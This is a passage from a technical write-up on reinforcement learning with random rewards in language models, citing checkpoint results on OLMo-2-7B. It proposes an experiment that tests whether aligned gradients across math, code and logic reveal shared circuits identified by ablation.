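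Random rewards are a less neutral control for a full training run. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with random rewards and found that some runs improved dramatically on synthetic arithmetic problems. In one experiment, they trained two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other from shortly after the start of the next stage, which used more carefully selected data.

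| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint | Best final accuracy, earlier checkpoint | Best final accuracy, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 | 9.5% | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 | 14.0% | 57.0% |

The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5% and the later one at 13.5%. Since the training signal was the same, the difference must come from what the models could already do.

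The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems then rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

If two domains' weight edits align after training with random rewards, feedback about correctness can't have caused the alignment. Training may instead have made an existing skill easier to use in both domains, so the alignment isn't necessarily noise. One proposed mechanism is that GRPO's clipping favors behavior to which the model already assigns high probability, which would be one way of sharpening the model's confidence. Mao and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this explanation.

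### A test that would carry weight

A convincing test would compare gradients and circuits in the same model:

1. Train a model on math, code and logic together and save several checkpoints. At each one, compute all three domain gradients at the same weights, on new prompts, for every module in every layer.
2. Measure split-half cosines for each domain and module, and judge the cosines between domains against them.
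3. Compute gradients for rewards that depend only on format or only on length, and remove the components along them from the domain gradients. Random rewards give the chance level for whatever alignment remains.
4. Locate the components for a specific skill, such as checking an answer, by switching off parts of the model in one domain. Compute the gradient cosines again using only those components' weights, and compare them with random components of the same size at the same depth.
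5. Switch off the same components in all three domains. Give the model finished solutions, half of them wrong, and see whether it can still tell which are right. Include a task that needs no checking, to detect general damage.

The fifth step decides whether the domains share the components, and the fourth whether the gradients would have revealed it.

| | Gradients align on the components | Gradients don't align on the components |
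|---|---|---|
| Switching them off breaks checking in both domains | A shared circuit that both domains would change in similar ways | A shared circuit that is already good enough, receives different inputs or gets opposite changes |
| Switching them off breaks checking in only one domain | Alignment from some other use of the same weights | No sign of a shared circuit |

One set of components would give only one example, but repeating the last two steps for every attention head would give hundreds. Each head would have one number for how well the gradients align on it and another for how much both domains depend on it. The correlation between the two numbers across heads would show whether aligned gradients are a useful sign of shared circuits.

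Separate studies have covered many parts of the experiment needed to answer this question. Ding and colleagues computed gradient cosines for every module during joint training, but did not include logic or compute split-half cosines. *GradAlign* used coin-flip rewards to test gradient cosines within math. Nagar and Tan ran a format control for accuracy, but not for gradients. Lee and colleagues located checking heads in a model trained on Countdown. Han and colleagues tested shared neurons across arithmetic, logic and code, but did not study written reasoning or compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

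None of these studies measures domain gradients on components identified by ablation. Ding and colleagues' rollback comes closest because it targets neurons chosen partly by the direction of their edits. But it reverses the changes made in training without disabling the neurons, so it can't show whether math and question answering both depend on them. Lee and colleagues' model would be a practical place to start because it is small and three of its critical heads are already known, though researchers would first have to train it on code and logic as well.
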